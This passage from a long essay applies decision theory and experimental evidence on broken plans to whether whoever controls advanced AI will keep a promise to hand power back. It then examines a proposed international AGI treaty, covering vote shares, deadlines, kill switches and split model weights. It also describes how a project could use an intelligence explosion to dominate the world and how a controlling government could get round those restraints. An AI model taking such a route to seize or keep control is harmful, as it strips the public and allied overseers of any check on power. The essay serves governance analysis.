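The economist Mark Machina reached a similar conclusion in 1989 with a different argument. He argued that a risk still matters after it has passed, because the person has borne it and in that sense has "consumed" it. In the same way, a lunch that someone has eaten still affects what they want for dinner. A controller who considers only what can still happen ignores those past risks and treats the due date as the start of a new problem.

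In Machina's method, as Lotito describes it, the controller applies the original formula to the whole original gamble, including the half that can no longer happen. Redistributing therefore still scores 64 and keeping power still scores 58.75. Lotito considers this model substantially equivalent to McClennen's, and both controllers redistribute. But Machina's controller prefers to redistribute when the time comes, while McClennen's redistributes despite preferring not to.

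A chance that has passed clearly does matter in some cases. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss an example by the economist Peter Diamond, in which somebody has one good to give to either Robbie or Bobbie, who are equally deserving. Many people would toss a coin to give each an equal chance. If Robbie won, someone who looked only ahead would again have to choose between giving him the good and tossing a coin for it, so they would want to toss again. The natural reply is that they shouldn't, because Bobbie has already had his chance.

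It is less clear that the missed easy success matters in the same way. Bobbie's chance matters because he had a claim to it. An REU planner cares about the easy success only as part of the overall spread of outcomes, and by the due date that spread no longer describes what can happen. A defender of Machina can reply that the planner took a single gamble and should judge it as a whole, but would then have to say when the gamble began.

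The answer can change what the planner should do. Suppose keeping power is worth 55 instead of 45. At the start, planning to keep it scores 66.25 and planning to redistribute it scores 64, so the planner would not sincerely promise to redistribute it. Now suppose that shortly before the project began, the world had an even chance of reaching the best future by some other means, but didn't reach it. If the planner also counts that missed chance, redistributing power scores 81 and keeping it scores 80.3, so a promise to redistribute it would be sincere.

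Machina's method applies the original preferences from the first point in the tree. This determines the choice once somebody has drawn the tree, but it doesn't explain why a chance the world missed in year one should count for more than one it missed the year before.

### A reason to redistribute, or a new preference?

On McClennen's account, the controller prefers to keep power but deliberately redistributes it anyway. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson object in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that choosing against one's preferences to fulfil an earlier plan "would seem to defy the very notion of preference". If the controller cares about honouring commitments, they argue, that should already be reflected in how the controller values the outcomes. They suggest that defenders of resolute choice may have in mind a different kind of decision tree, in which the later "choice" isn't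 free.

In the staged plan, their advice amounts to subtracting something from the value of keeping power. If breaking the promise lowers that value by more than 9 points, the controller prefers to redistribute and doesn't have to overcome a wish to keep power. Such a person is easy to mistake for a resolute chooser, but the two differ in how much they would sacrifice. With the original figures, a resolute controller will give up as much as 16 points on the due date to carry out a plan that ranked first at the start, but that limit would be lower if the easy success had looked less likely. Someone who simply values keeping promises would make the same sacrifice however good the project's prospects had looked.

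Other parties might therefore prefer to deal with the second kind of person, especially when a project's early prospects are poor. If the chance of an easy success were only 10%, and keeping power were still worth 45, a planner who relied on resolve alone would intend from the start to keep power.

Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, describes resolute choice as adjusting one's preferences to fit a plan after choosing it. A controller who does this acts on a new preference, which avoids Steele and Stefánsson's objection. Rabinowicz argues that such adjustment is compatible with foresight, and calls the combination *wise choice*. For the staged plan, wise choice seems to mean that planners should predict whether their preferences will adjust, and start the project only if they expect to come to prefer redistributing control.

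To defend wise choice, Rabinowicz must reject both consequentialism, under the name of *separability*, and the assumption that a plan carried out in stages is equivalent to the same plan chosen once and for all. Resolve also becomes a matter of fact about a particular person, so a planner who wrongly expects their preferences to adjust will do exactly what a naive planner does.

Thoma defends acting against the later preference. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, she refers to her earlier argument that resolute choice can be rational as long as a person's goals consist only of the outcomes they want. On this view, the planner's scores of 58.75 and 64 and the controller's scores of 45 and 36 are all judgments about the best means to those goals. Someone who redistributes acts against one of these judgments but doesn't betray any goal. This seems a good answer to the charge that resolute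 people act irrationally. But a controller who keeps power doesn't betray any goal either, so by this argument, redistribution is permissible but not required.

The case against dominated plans doesn't require the planner to follow through either. Thoma points out that people who violate expected utility theory can avoid sure losses without being strictly resolute. A planner who turns the trustee away and later keeps power hasn't carried out a dominated plan, because keeping power does better than redistributing in every world where redistribution would fail. A planner whose only aim is to avoid paying the trustee for nothing can achieve it whether or not they keep the promise.

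Buchak declines to choose between the time-slice and holistic views of agency, and therefore also between sophisticated and resolute choice. She defines resolute choice more loosely than McClennen's critics tend to. On her definition, a resolute person picks a plan and sticks to it, and the plan may be the one the earliest self prefers or a compromise among all the selves.

### A compromise that later selves could accept

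Jaffray describes one possible compromise of that kind. He compares always following the first plan to a dictatorship of the initial self, and doubts that later selves would put up with it. He would instead have each self agree to limits on what it will do, with the aim that together the selves never carry out a dominated plan.

The smallest such limit is to refuse any action that isn't part of at least one undominated plan. This stops a person from falling for money pumps or paying to avoid information. But the person can still end up following a dominated plan, because two selves may each take an action from a different undominated plan. In an example from Jaffray with eight possible states, each action is defensible on its own, but another available combination of actions would have paid slightly more in every state.

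His fuller procedure starts with a list of undominated plans, found by assigning many different sets of probabilities to the states and working out which plan has the highest expected gain under each set. The selves then work backwards from the last choice, each picking their favourite from the listed plans that remain possible. The result is always undominated because they can pick only from plans on the list.

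Jaffray thinks it unrealistic to expect unlimited cooperation, so he adds a tolerance. Each self will accept a plan worse than the best one they know they could get, but only by up to a fixed amount. If every plan on the list exceeds at least one self's tolerance, no compromise exists and the procedure fails.

Jaffray's examples use Choquet expected utility, of which Buchak's rule is a special case, so we can try the procedure on the staged plan. If each self will give up at least 9 points, the controller accepts redistribution and the planner gets the plan worth 64. Suppose instead that each self will give up only 5 points, and that the planner must choose between running the project and hiring the trustee. The procedure excludes hiring the trustee because that plan is dominated. The controller won't accept redistribution, so the only plan left is to run the project and keep power. That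 plan is worth 58.75 to the planner, while hiring the trustee is worth 62.

The planner has then avoided a dominated plan by adopting one they like less, and nobody redistributes power. People who wanted power redistributed would have been better off if the planner had hired the trustee.

A controller who doesn't know the odds would have to tolerate a far larger loss to carry out the plan. In the version based on Ellsberg's urn, carrying it out once state Y turns out to be false would mean giving up all 33.3 points that keeping power is worth.

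### Many small bets and one large one

Thoma raises a different difficulty for people who combine REU with resolve. Samuelson's colleague refused a single bet, worth −$25 under REU, but would have accepted a hundred. Two together are still worth −$12.50, but three are worth about $9, so the colleague should accept a set of three. A hundred are worth about $4,005.

Suppose the bets come one a day for a hundred days. A sophisticated colleague predicts that they would refuse the last bet, therefore the one before it, and so on, so they refuse them all. Before the first bet, they would pay up to about $4,005 to bind themselves to accept every bet. A resolute colleague accepts all hundred without paying to be bound.

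The argument so far favours resolve, but people take risks throughout life, and Thoma asks why a resolute person should ever consider one risk alone. Decision theorists commonly hold that a simplified decision is rational only if the person has good reason to think they would decide the same way after taking everything relevant into account. For a resolute REU maximiser, every later gamble is relevant, even an unrelated one. In Thoma's example, someone planning two days' travel to work chooses to cycle, which is slow but reliable. If they also plan where to have lunch, with stakes of the same size, they switch to the less reliable train and choose the riskier restaurant.

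Over a lifetime of small, independent gambles, the risks average out, so a resolute REU maximiser acts almost like an expected-utility maximiser. Such a person no longer makes the cautious choices that made the theory attractive, such as refusing the single bet, as the colleague did.

A defender of REU can avoid this result by letting people choose how many decisions to consider at once, or by letting them be resolute only some of the time. But then the same person, with the same risk function, may accept all, some or none of the bets. Thoma concludes that the risk function would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk or give much guidance about what to do.

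A planner who has become nearly an expected-utility maximiser will keep a promise to redistribute without needing any resolve. But a planner who may choose which decisions to group together can consider the whole project when making the promise, then consider the handover alone when it is due and keep power. Both choices would be rational under REU if it allowed that much freedom.

How far the averaging applies to a decision about who controls advanced AI depends less on the number of gambles than on whether they are independent. Suppose the controller could hand over power separately in several regions, each with an equal share of the 100 points and its own 0.6 chance of success. With three regions, handing over power in all of them is worth 44.8, just short of the 45 from keeping it. With four, it is worth 46.6, so the controller would prefer to redistribute on the due date and nobody would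 have to act against a preference.

But if all the regions succeed or fail together, redistribution is still worth 36 however many regions there are. Handing over control of advanced AI seems closer to this case, because the recipients would probably be using similar systems and a disaster in one place might spread. So averaging helps least with the kind of project in which an REU planner would most need resolve.

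### When the controller is someone else

McClennen's case for resolve is about one person who adopts a plan and later carries it out, but in a staged plan someone else may hold power by year five. McClennen suggested in *Rethinking rational cooperation* (1998) that if people can coordinate with their own future selves, similar reasoning might show that different people can coordinate with one another more than the standard theory allows. How well this reasoning applies to a staged plan depends on who the controller is.

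A successor with the same values and attitude to risk as the planner can rank the plans afresh on taking office. With the original figures, they will rank redistributing first if the chance of the easy success is still above about 23%, and keeping power first if it is lower. A successor who takes over early enough can therefore adopt the plan sincerely, and from then on McClennen's argument applies to them as it did to the planner. If a project expects to change leaders, it makes sense to do so before the results come in and to ask the new leader to endorse the plan immediately.

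A successor who takes over after the easy success has failed to happen never ranked redistribution first or resolved to carry it out, so they have no earlier self to cooperate with. Machina's argument doesn't help much, because the successor lived through the earlier risk like everybody else but didn't choose to take it. Jaffray's second reason for cooperation also doesn't apply, because successors can hide their intentions from the people who appoint them.

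Such a successor may still have a reason to redistribute, though a different one. Buchak reports that the philosopher David Gauthier rejects the comparison between other people and past selves. Gauthier thinks that we should always take other people's concerns seriously, but that our own past concerns can stop mattering once we no longer embrace them. If so, the successor may owe the planner's wishes more respect than the planner would later have owed them. This moral reason would apply equally to a successor who maximised expected utility.

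Institutions are a more promising case, since they can outlast their members and still be bound by past decisions. McClennen (1993) argues in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* that people often benefit from treating constitutional rules as real constraints on their choices. On the standard theory of rational choice, a rule is only a maxim that people follow when it suits them. McClennen thinks that people who reason this way have to settle for a second-best outcome.

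The philosopher Natalie Gold goes in the opposite direction, using a theory about groups to explain individual willpower. The theory, *team reasoning*, was developed to understand how people in groups cooperate, and it allows a team to be an agent as well as each of its members. On her account, a person resists temptation by reasoning as a member of a team made up of their successive selves. The members of a project's board could likewise ask what the project as a whole should do, and their answer might lead them back to the plan worth 64.

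But a board acts only through its current members. If each of them considers only what can still happen, they will all prefer to keep power, and they may be able to amend the rule that requires them to give it up. The voting procedure can reduce the number of members who must be resolute. If the board redistributes power by default and needs a two-thirds majority to do anything else, slightly more than a third of its members can carry out the plan against the wishes of the rest. Under simple majority voting, it would take a majority.

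In the last case, the public authorises the plan but can't enforce it. The public takes the planner's role, but its resolve doesn't help because it has no decision to make on the due date. It can only predict at the start what the controller will do. If the public shares the planner's attitude to risk, it should authorise the project only if it is at least 68% sure that the controller will redistribute. This is the same threshold as for a commitment device that might fail.

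The argument from mutual benefit also looks weak here. The public does its part first, by consenting, and the controller then gains nothing by doing its own. If the two sides renegotiated on the due date, the controller would have nearly all the bargaining power. McClennen warns that terms based on bargaining power or threats tend to lead to conflict that harms everyone involved, but he leaves that problem for another occasion. The prospect of such conflict would hardly deter a controller who has little to fear from the public.

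Machina's argument holds up somewhat better. The public lived with the danger for five years and accepted a 0.2 chance of ending with nothing as part of a plan with a 0.8 chance of the best future. A controller who acts on the public's behalf has some reason to judge the handover as part of that plan, even if they would judge a gamble of their own differently.

The public may have changed its mind too. If it is as cautious as the planner and looks only ahead, it will also want the controller to keep power, and the controller could then claim to be giving people what they now want. But while personal resolutions are fragile partly because people can release themselves from them, only the public can release the controller from a promise made to the public. A controller who wants to be released has to ask, in a vote that the controller doesn't run.

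## What people do in two-stage experiments

If the public can't enforce a promise to redistribute power, it has to predict whether the controller will keep that promise. Nobody has tested whether people who control advanced AI keep such promises, but economists have often asked people to plan their choices in a small two-stage gamble and then watched what they did at the second stage.

### Reversals with known and unknown odds

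Tests with known odds often use the *common ratio effect*, the pattern of preferences in McClennen's problem from the last section. For example, many people prefer £30 for sure to an 80% chance of £50, but when both chances are divided by four, they prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30.

Suppose you must win a draw, with a 25% chance, before you can have either the £30 or the gamble. You might have to choose between them before the draw or after it. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, gave different groups different versions of such a problem, with real money at stake, to find out which principle of dynamic choice people violate. They tested reduction, separability (roughly what we have called consequentialism), timing independence, and the principle that it shouldn't matter how a problem is presented. People violated only *timing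 independence*, which requires them to make the same choice before the draw as after it.

This failure matters most for a staged plan, because the planner chooses before the draw and the controller chooses after it. Separability survived, so people seem to have treated the later choice much as if there had never been a draw. Machina's controller, who still counts risks that have passed, would not do that. However, *When Allais meets Ulysses*, a later study that gave the same people several problems, also reports violations of reduction and finds that they depend on how large the probabilities are.

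Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, tested how 90 people in Mannheim bet when some of the odds were unknown. The urn held 10 yellow balls and 20 that were blue or green in an unknown proportion. Participants chose between betting on yellow and on blue, and between betting on "yellow or green" and on "blue or green", with €4 for each winning bet. They then made both choices again on the understanding that the ball wasn't green. If yellow stands for state R, blue for B and green for Y, the second pair of bets represents the choice between keeping power and redistributing it.

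Dominiak and colleagues set aside six people who had no preference in at least one choice. Of the 84 others, 46 were averse to ambiguity, and so had first chosen yellow and "blue or green". Their later choices can be worked out from the published figures.

| Choices once green was ruled out | People | Equivalent in the staged plan |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, and "yellow or green" | 29 | Keep power |
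| Blue, and "yellow or green" | 5 | Keep power |
| Yellow, and "blue or green" | 6 | Redistribute |
| Blue, and "blue or green" | 6 | Redistribute |

So 34 of the 46 abandoned the choice equivalent to redistributing. The largest group chose exactly as a maxmin controller who updates prior by prior would. Only the six who stuck to both original choices were dynamically consistent, a smaller share than random choice would produce.

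These participants only had to imagine learning that the ball wasn't green. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* (2021), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues actually told 157 people in Rotterdam whether the number on a card was odd or even. Half of the 200 cards had odd numbers and half had even. Each half had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, in the same unknown mix. A participant who bet on blue if the number was odd and yellow if it was even therefore had a known 67 in 200 chance of winning €10. After learning that the number was odd, for example, the participant didn't know the chance of winning with blue, and only red offered known odds.

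About a third of the participants were averse to ambiguity, and most of them based their new choice only on what could still happen. Violations of dynamic consistency were about twice as common as violations of consequentialism. The smaller share of ambiguity-averse people may be due to a charge for choosing known odds, which lowered the expected prize by 5 cents. If such a small charge changed their choices, many people's aversion to unknown odds may be weak.

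### How many people see it coming

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to sort 50 students at the University of York into the three kinds of chooser. They used 12 decision trees with prizes of up to £150. In some trees, as in McClennen's problem, students could either enter a draw whose winners then chose between a sure sum and a gamble, or take a slightly improved ticket for the sure sum.

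Choices alone can't always show what someone expected to do later, so the students also bid against one another for the right to play each decision tree. Naive and resolute students should both bid as though they will carry out the plan they like best, while a sophisticated student who expects to abandon that plan should bid less. Hey and Lotito classified most students as naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few as sophisticated.

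Such classifications are uncertain. Hey and Lotito note that people asked the same question twice in an experiment give different answers 25–35% of the time. They allowed for this noise in their analysis, but 12 trees provide little evidence about any one student.

Georgalos (2016) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with an investment task in which participants didn't know the odds. Among those who weren't neutral about ambiguity, most were sophisticated, and only a few were naive or resolute. The difference may come from the unknown odds, the task or the statistical methods. Other parties therefore can't assume they know whether a planner who will later reverse the plan expects to do so.

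### Planning to stop, then chasing losses

*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) compared people's plans with their later choices in a brokerage's records and in experiments with 2,621 participants. The brokerage had 187,521 customers in more than 150 countries, who mostly bet on exchange rates with borrowed money. Whenever they opened a position, they had to set a loss limit and a gain limit at which the brokerage would close it automatically. They could move the limits or close the position themselves at any time.

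For 46% of traders, the most frequent plan was a *loss-exit* plan, with the loss limit closer to the opening price than the gain limit. Another 32% usually did the reverse, and 22% usually kept the default of equal distances. But when a position lost money, traders most often moved the loss limit further away, and when it made money, they most often sold before it reached the gain limit. Taking borrowing into account, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit and closed with a loss limit 5.46 points larger than its gain limit.

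The traders held half of their positions for less than four hours, which left little time for important news to arrive. Still, they may have changed their minds about exchange rates, and they knew all along that they could move the limits. Heimer and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 295 people, who could bet 50 cents at a time on a fair gamble that either doubled the stake or lost it. One group could make a single bet. Another had $13, could bet up to 26 times and decided after each result whether to go on. A third group could do the same but first set binding limits on their losses and gains.

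Among the people in the third group who chose to play, 84% set a tighter limit on losses than on gains. On average, they planned to stop after losing $4.20 or winning $7.99. But members of the group that decided as it went along were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. Chance decided who lost that bet, so the losers weren't simply keener gamblers.

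Some people seem to have foreseen this, as a sophisticated planner would. With binding limits, 94 of 99 people placed the first bet, about 13 percentage points more than in the group without limits. Telling people that no strategy could change their expected winnings made no difference, so a belief that the limits would make them money wasn't why they played.

But people were much worse at judging whether a device would work. In another experiment, 149 people set limits that they could override. They were as willing to start gambling as people with binding limits, yet 80.7% of those who reached a limit kept gambling. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". An unenforceable promise to redistribute could do similar harm by leading a planner or the public to accept a project they would otherwise have refused. The cautious public in the last section needed to be at least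 68% sure that the controller would redistribute, while fewer than 20% of the gamblers who reached their limit stopped there.

Another experiment by Heimer and colleagues bears on whether such departures are mistakes. After 160 other people had made their first bet, they were asked how much they were willing to win or lose in total, including the result of that bet. Both winners and losers again set tighter limits on losses. Heimer and colleagues take this as support for judging people's welfare by their original plans. The result also bears on Siniscalchi's argument that reflection wouldn't correct an ambiguity-averse planner's reversal, because drawing these gamblers' attention to the totals was enough to bring back the original pattern. But a different question might have undermined the plan, so the result doesn't prove that the plan was what they really wanted.

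In an earlier round of experiments, Heimer and colleagues found the same pattern among 940 people who bet 10 cents at a time. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication since Heimer and colleagues published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in January 2025. Two new lines of work could test the finding in other ways:

- De Giorgi, Omar and Post (2026), in *Plan Revisions in Dynamic Portfolio Choice*, registered an experiment in August 2026 that will compare people's investments with their own earlier plans for every possible situation. They expect people to take more risk than planned after gains as well as losses, whereas Heimer and colleagues found that people stopped early after gains. They have not posted any results.
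- Ebert and Voigt (2023), in *Eliciting Stopping Times*, propose a method for recording plans that depend on the time as well as on past results. A pair of limits can't express a plan to stop after ten rounds, which is closer to a promise with a due date.

### Why Buchak's rule doesn't explain the gamblers

Heimer and colleagues explain their results with *cumulative prospect theory*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. Like REU, it lets the weight on an outcome differ from its probability, but it also measures outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, such as the money a person started with. People are typically cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid a loss, and they give extra weight to small chances of extreme results.

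Suppose you can toss a coin twice for $1 each, and you plan to stop if you lose the first toss. This plan gives you a 1/4 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of breaking even and a 1/2 chance of losing $1. Because you overweight the small chance of $2, the plan may appeal to you even if a single toss wouldn't. If you win the first toss, though, you choose between a sure gain of $1 and an even chance of $2 or nothing, and your caution about gains makes you stop. If you lose it, you choose between a sure loss of $1 and an even chance of losing $2 or nothing, so you play on.

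Buchak's formula has the same form as *rank-dependent utility*, an older theory in economics with no reference point. Heimer and colleagues find that rank-dependent utility can produce reversals, but not this combination of planning to stop after losses and then stopping after gains. Someone with r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars would never have started, since they would value a single $1 toss at −$0.50 and the two-toss plan at −$0.625. The gamblers' behavior is therefore evidence that people break plans about risk, but not that they do so for the REU planner's reason. The urn experiments are closer to the theory they illustrate, because most ambiguity-averse participants in Mannheim reversed as maxmin with prior-by-prior updating predicts.

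### From gamblers to a controller of AI

To predict what a disappointed controller will do using prospect theory, we must first choose a reference point. In the example with known odds, a controller who measures from 0 sees keeping power as a sure gain of 45 and redistributing it as a 0.6 chance of gaining 100. A controller who had counted on getting 100, and measures from there, sees keeping power as a sure loss of 55 and redistributing it as a 0.4 chance of losing 100. If we treat these figures as amounts of money and use Tversky and Kahneman's original parameter estimates, the first controller narrowly prefers to keep power and the second clearly prefers to redistribute it.

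So chasing losses could lead a controller to keep the promise, but it could also lead them to delay the handover, if the gamble that appeals to them is to continue the project for another year in the hope that it will still succeed. Delaying seems closer to what the traders did when they moved their loss limits.

The laboratory stakes were also tiny. A controller deciding whether to give up power, rather than a bet on a yellow ball, might think much harder or be much more reluctant. And the participants were gambling for themselves. If Buchak is right that we should be more cautious on other people's behalf, a controller might reverse the plan even if the same person would carry out a private gamble as planned, but none of these experiments tested that.

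The experiments don't show that people are rational to choose as most participants did. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, Sadowski and Sarver (2026) ask which ways of updating preferences evolution would favour. In their model, the favoured ways are dynamically consistent and systematically violate consequentialism, the reverse of what most ambiguity-averse people did in Mannheim and Rotterdam. An evolutionary advantage doesn't prove rationality, but the result counts against assuming that people consider only what lies ahead because doing so serves them well.

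No participant had to answer to a board, a court or a public that remembered the promise. The brokerage came closest to an institution with rules, but it let customers change their limits whenever they liked. These results are therefore most relevant to a controller who can change the terms of the handover without anyone else's consent.

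## An interim treaty for an international AGI project

Unlike the traders who moved their loss limits, a controller under a treaty might need permission to change its plan. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should handle the arrival of very capable AI, has drafted such a treaty. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a US-led coalition hold a temporary monopoly on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) and negotiate permanent terms later. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks, at any level of expertise, more cheaply than people can.

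Forethought doesn't mention risk functions, ambiguity or dynamic inconsistency. Applying them to its treaty is our analysis, and Forethought hasn't endorsed it.

### How a project could become a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the promise to renegotiate matters. The most obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to have the final say over which goals and rules an AGI will follow. If the AGI obeys, the board controls both it and its successors.

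An *intelligence explosion* might follow, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. This could give the project enough of an advantage to dominate the world. Forethought imagines it automating more than 99% of the economy, building an army, disarming other powers without bloodshed and stopping rivals from developing superintelligence. The project might give power back, perhaps by publishing its models, "but that would be the project's choice".

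Forethought thinks the possibility that an AGI project ends up governing the world is worth planning for, and says how likely it is depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated AI progress is. A private company is the least likely to end up in that position, because its own government can watch it and take it over, while a coalition of governments has fewer rivals able to check it.

Forethought therefore wants several democracies to share control under explicitly temporary terms. It argues that designing a good world government is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with AGI's help. This is a sensible reason to wait, but waiting delays the negotiation until a time when the controller may need other countries least.

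*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar 2026) gives a simple argument for involving several countries. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a democracy's leader would try to make the project autocratic. If four such leaders would all have to agree, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the four risks are independent, but one political movement could win power in several countries. Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter on the note, warns about such correlated failures. The calculation also depends on the voting rules, which determine how many governments would have to agree.

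### Who would vote on what

Forethought calls its proposed organisation "Intelsat for AGI", after the body that built the first global communications satellite system. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to the supply of computer chips. China, Taiwan and large companies could join later.

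Members would need the organisation's approval to train any AI model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations. Non-member countries that accepted the ban would receive some of the profits, access to AI services and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

Votes follow equity, the ownership shares in the project:

| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
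|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries that accept the ban | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

The United States could settle most questions alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as a deliberate trade, in which other countries influence only a few major decisions so that the United States is more likely to accept the plan. Those decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and they include the rules that the AI follows, when to deploy a model or publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and amendments to the treaty. Forethought's summary of the proposal adds that two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must agree.

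The draft treaty itself leaves out that second condition, which could matter a great deal. If the two-thirds rule counts all equity, the United States needs nearly every other founder, since it and the other founders together hold 67%. But company-held shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the rule counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. It could also do so at the outset if unsold shares didn't count. Only the founders' rule would then give the allies a say, and the 20% in the argument about autocratic leaders would apply without any multiplication.

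Forethought describes the notes as work in progress on a line of research that it doesn't plan to continue, and expects the specifics to be wrong. It worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power, and isn't sure that the project would be better than well-regulated private companies. It also concedes that the founding group is unjust to most of the world's population. A footnote in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the same proposal posted on a discussion forum, adds that the author now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems safe.

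### If the negotiations fail

The draft's promise to redistribute is a single sentence, which requires definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If the project built AGI in 2030, the deadline would be 2035.

In a decision tree of the plan, governments choose at node 1, the United States at node 2 and the other founders at node 3.

```
[1]--- no treaty ---------> one government or private companies build AGI
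 |
 +--- sign
       |
       o--- modest lead ---> a negotiation in which others have leverage
       |
       +--- decisive lead --[2]--- accept new terms ---> redistribute
                             |
                             +--- block them --[3]--- halt the project

|

+--- do nothing ---> keep
```

The draft has no procedure for a failed negotiation, names nobody to convene the talks, and sets no penalty for missing the date. The United States can block the new terms whether they count as an amendment or a new treaty. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes, and the other holders have only 48% between them; a new treaty needs the United States to sign it. Enforcing the project's agreements is also a major decision that requires two-thirds, so the United States could block any penalty for its own obstruction.

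Other countries would find it harder to block a deal that the United States wanted. They would need more than a third of the votes, but the eight other founders have 15%, and adding the 10% reserved for countries that accept the ban brings the total to only 25%. Under the founders' rule, however, any four of those eight founders could stop a deal. Allies that benefited from the temporary arrangement might use that power to preserve it.

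If everyone missed the deadline, lawyers could argue about whether the temporary terms continued or lapsed. The United States would do well either way. It would still have 52% if the terms continued, and if they lapsed it would have half of the project's data centres on its own soil and no treaty limiting how it used them.

The controller may also influence when the five years begin. If there is doubt about whether AGI has arrived, an expert committee decides, but the draft doesn't specify who appoints it. Appointments aren't on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority would presumably be enough, and the United States has one. Forethought's definition of AGI is also strict. If some human experts were still cheaper than an AI system, the five years wouldn't have begun, even though the system could already give the project a decisive lead.

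### What each kind of planner would conclude

Suppose there is an even chance that the dangers will be over by the treaty's deadline, in which case any form of government will do well. If the dangers remain, extending American control secures a mediocre future, while sharing control could turn out very well or very badly. With the figures from the earlier example, a cautious US government would prefer to redistribute control when it signed the treaty, but would prefer to keep control if the deadline came and the dangers remained.

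A naive American government would sign in good faith and later block the new terms. Naive allies would trust the date and bargain too little over temporary terms that might become permanent.

Sophisticated allies would assume that the United States will keep its 52% unless something stops it, but they might sign anyway. In the earlier example, the planner, despite having foresight, still started the project unless the world's prospects without it were good enough. Forethought expects that allies who stayed out would have little control over AGI, and at worst none over their own future. A permanent minority share with some vetoes could be better for them. If so, they should use their bargaining power to negotiate the vote shares and the list of major decisions, and not count on the deadline.

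Countries outside the project have more reason to be wary, since they would give up their own frontier AI in exchange for promises they can't enforce. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that the prospect of a world government could drive such countries to steal model weights, cut corners on safety or attack data centres. A believable handover date might make these reactions less likely. If so, a reliable commitment device would make the project safer. The earlier calculation of the device's downsides didn't include this benefit.

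A resolute American government would sign and later accept the new terms despite preferring the old ones. But any five-year period includes a US presidential election, so the people who decide whether to accept the new terms may never have adopted that plan, unless the treaty provides for each new president to endorse it on taking office.

Forethought's case to Washington makes resolve less likely. Forethought argues that the plan would entrench American dominance in AI through a monopoly that the United States largely controls. A government that signs for this reason has adopted the plan in order to keep power, so the question of whether it will later follow through on giving up power doesn't arise.

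### Kill switches and divided weights

Forethought proposes two technical restraints on the United States that are not in the draft treaty's text. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. The project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds agreed.

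A kill switch makes keeping power riskier, so the cautious controller is easy to deter, even though its caution also tempts it to break the promise. Suppose the allies might halt the project if the United States blocked new terms, and that a halt would be worth 0. Redistributing is worth 36 to this controller when the outcome is in doubt. Keeping power is worth 45 if the allies are certain to do nothing, but less than 36 once there is an 11% chance that they will halt the project. If a halt were worth 22.5 instead, the chance would have to be about 23%.

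If each of the eight allies could halt the project alone, and each independently had a 1.5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them would halt it would already be above 11%. However, any one of them could also halt it by mistake, or to extract concessions unrelated to the handover.

The allies would also have to be willing to carry out their threat to halt the project. By the time they reach node 3, the United States has already blocked the new terms, and halting the project would mean giving up a future worth 45. If they look only at what can still happen, they will do nothing. A sophisticated American government would predict this and ignore the threat. So the plan may depend on allies resolute enough to carry out the threat even though they would rather not.

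Another weakness is that a government breaking the treaty can send soldiers to the data centres on its own territory to disconnect the switches. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* also concedes that the United States might never accept the switches. It suggests, crediting Lukas Finnveden, that each founder could instead own some of the project's chips and be able to destroy only those. This would be easier for the United States to accept, but the other founders could not shut down the American chips.

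Under the proposal, the project could divide the weights using Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method. To split a decryption key among nine founders, the project would choose a curve that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and give each founder a different point on it. If the curve is a polynomial of degree five, any six points determine it and so reveal the key, but five points reveal nothing about the key because, for every possible key, there is such a curve through those points.

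This protects a stored model well, but a model in use is harder to protect. The computers running it normally need the decrypted weights, and whoever controls the building might copy them. The founders would also have to agree to decrypt the model for everyday use, which would give the United States many chances to make a copy before the deadline. Forethought's proposal is conditional on technical feasibility.

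The project could also build restraint into the AI. Under the draft, the rules for the AI should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. If this worked, the project's most capable systems might not help an American government that tried to seize the project. Commitments that AI systems enforce raise separate questions, which come up again with AI 2040.

### What a controller might weigh on the date

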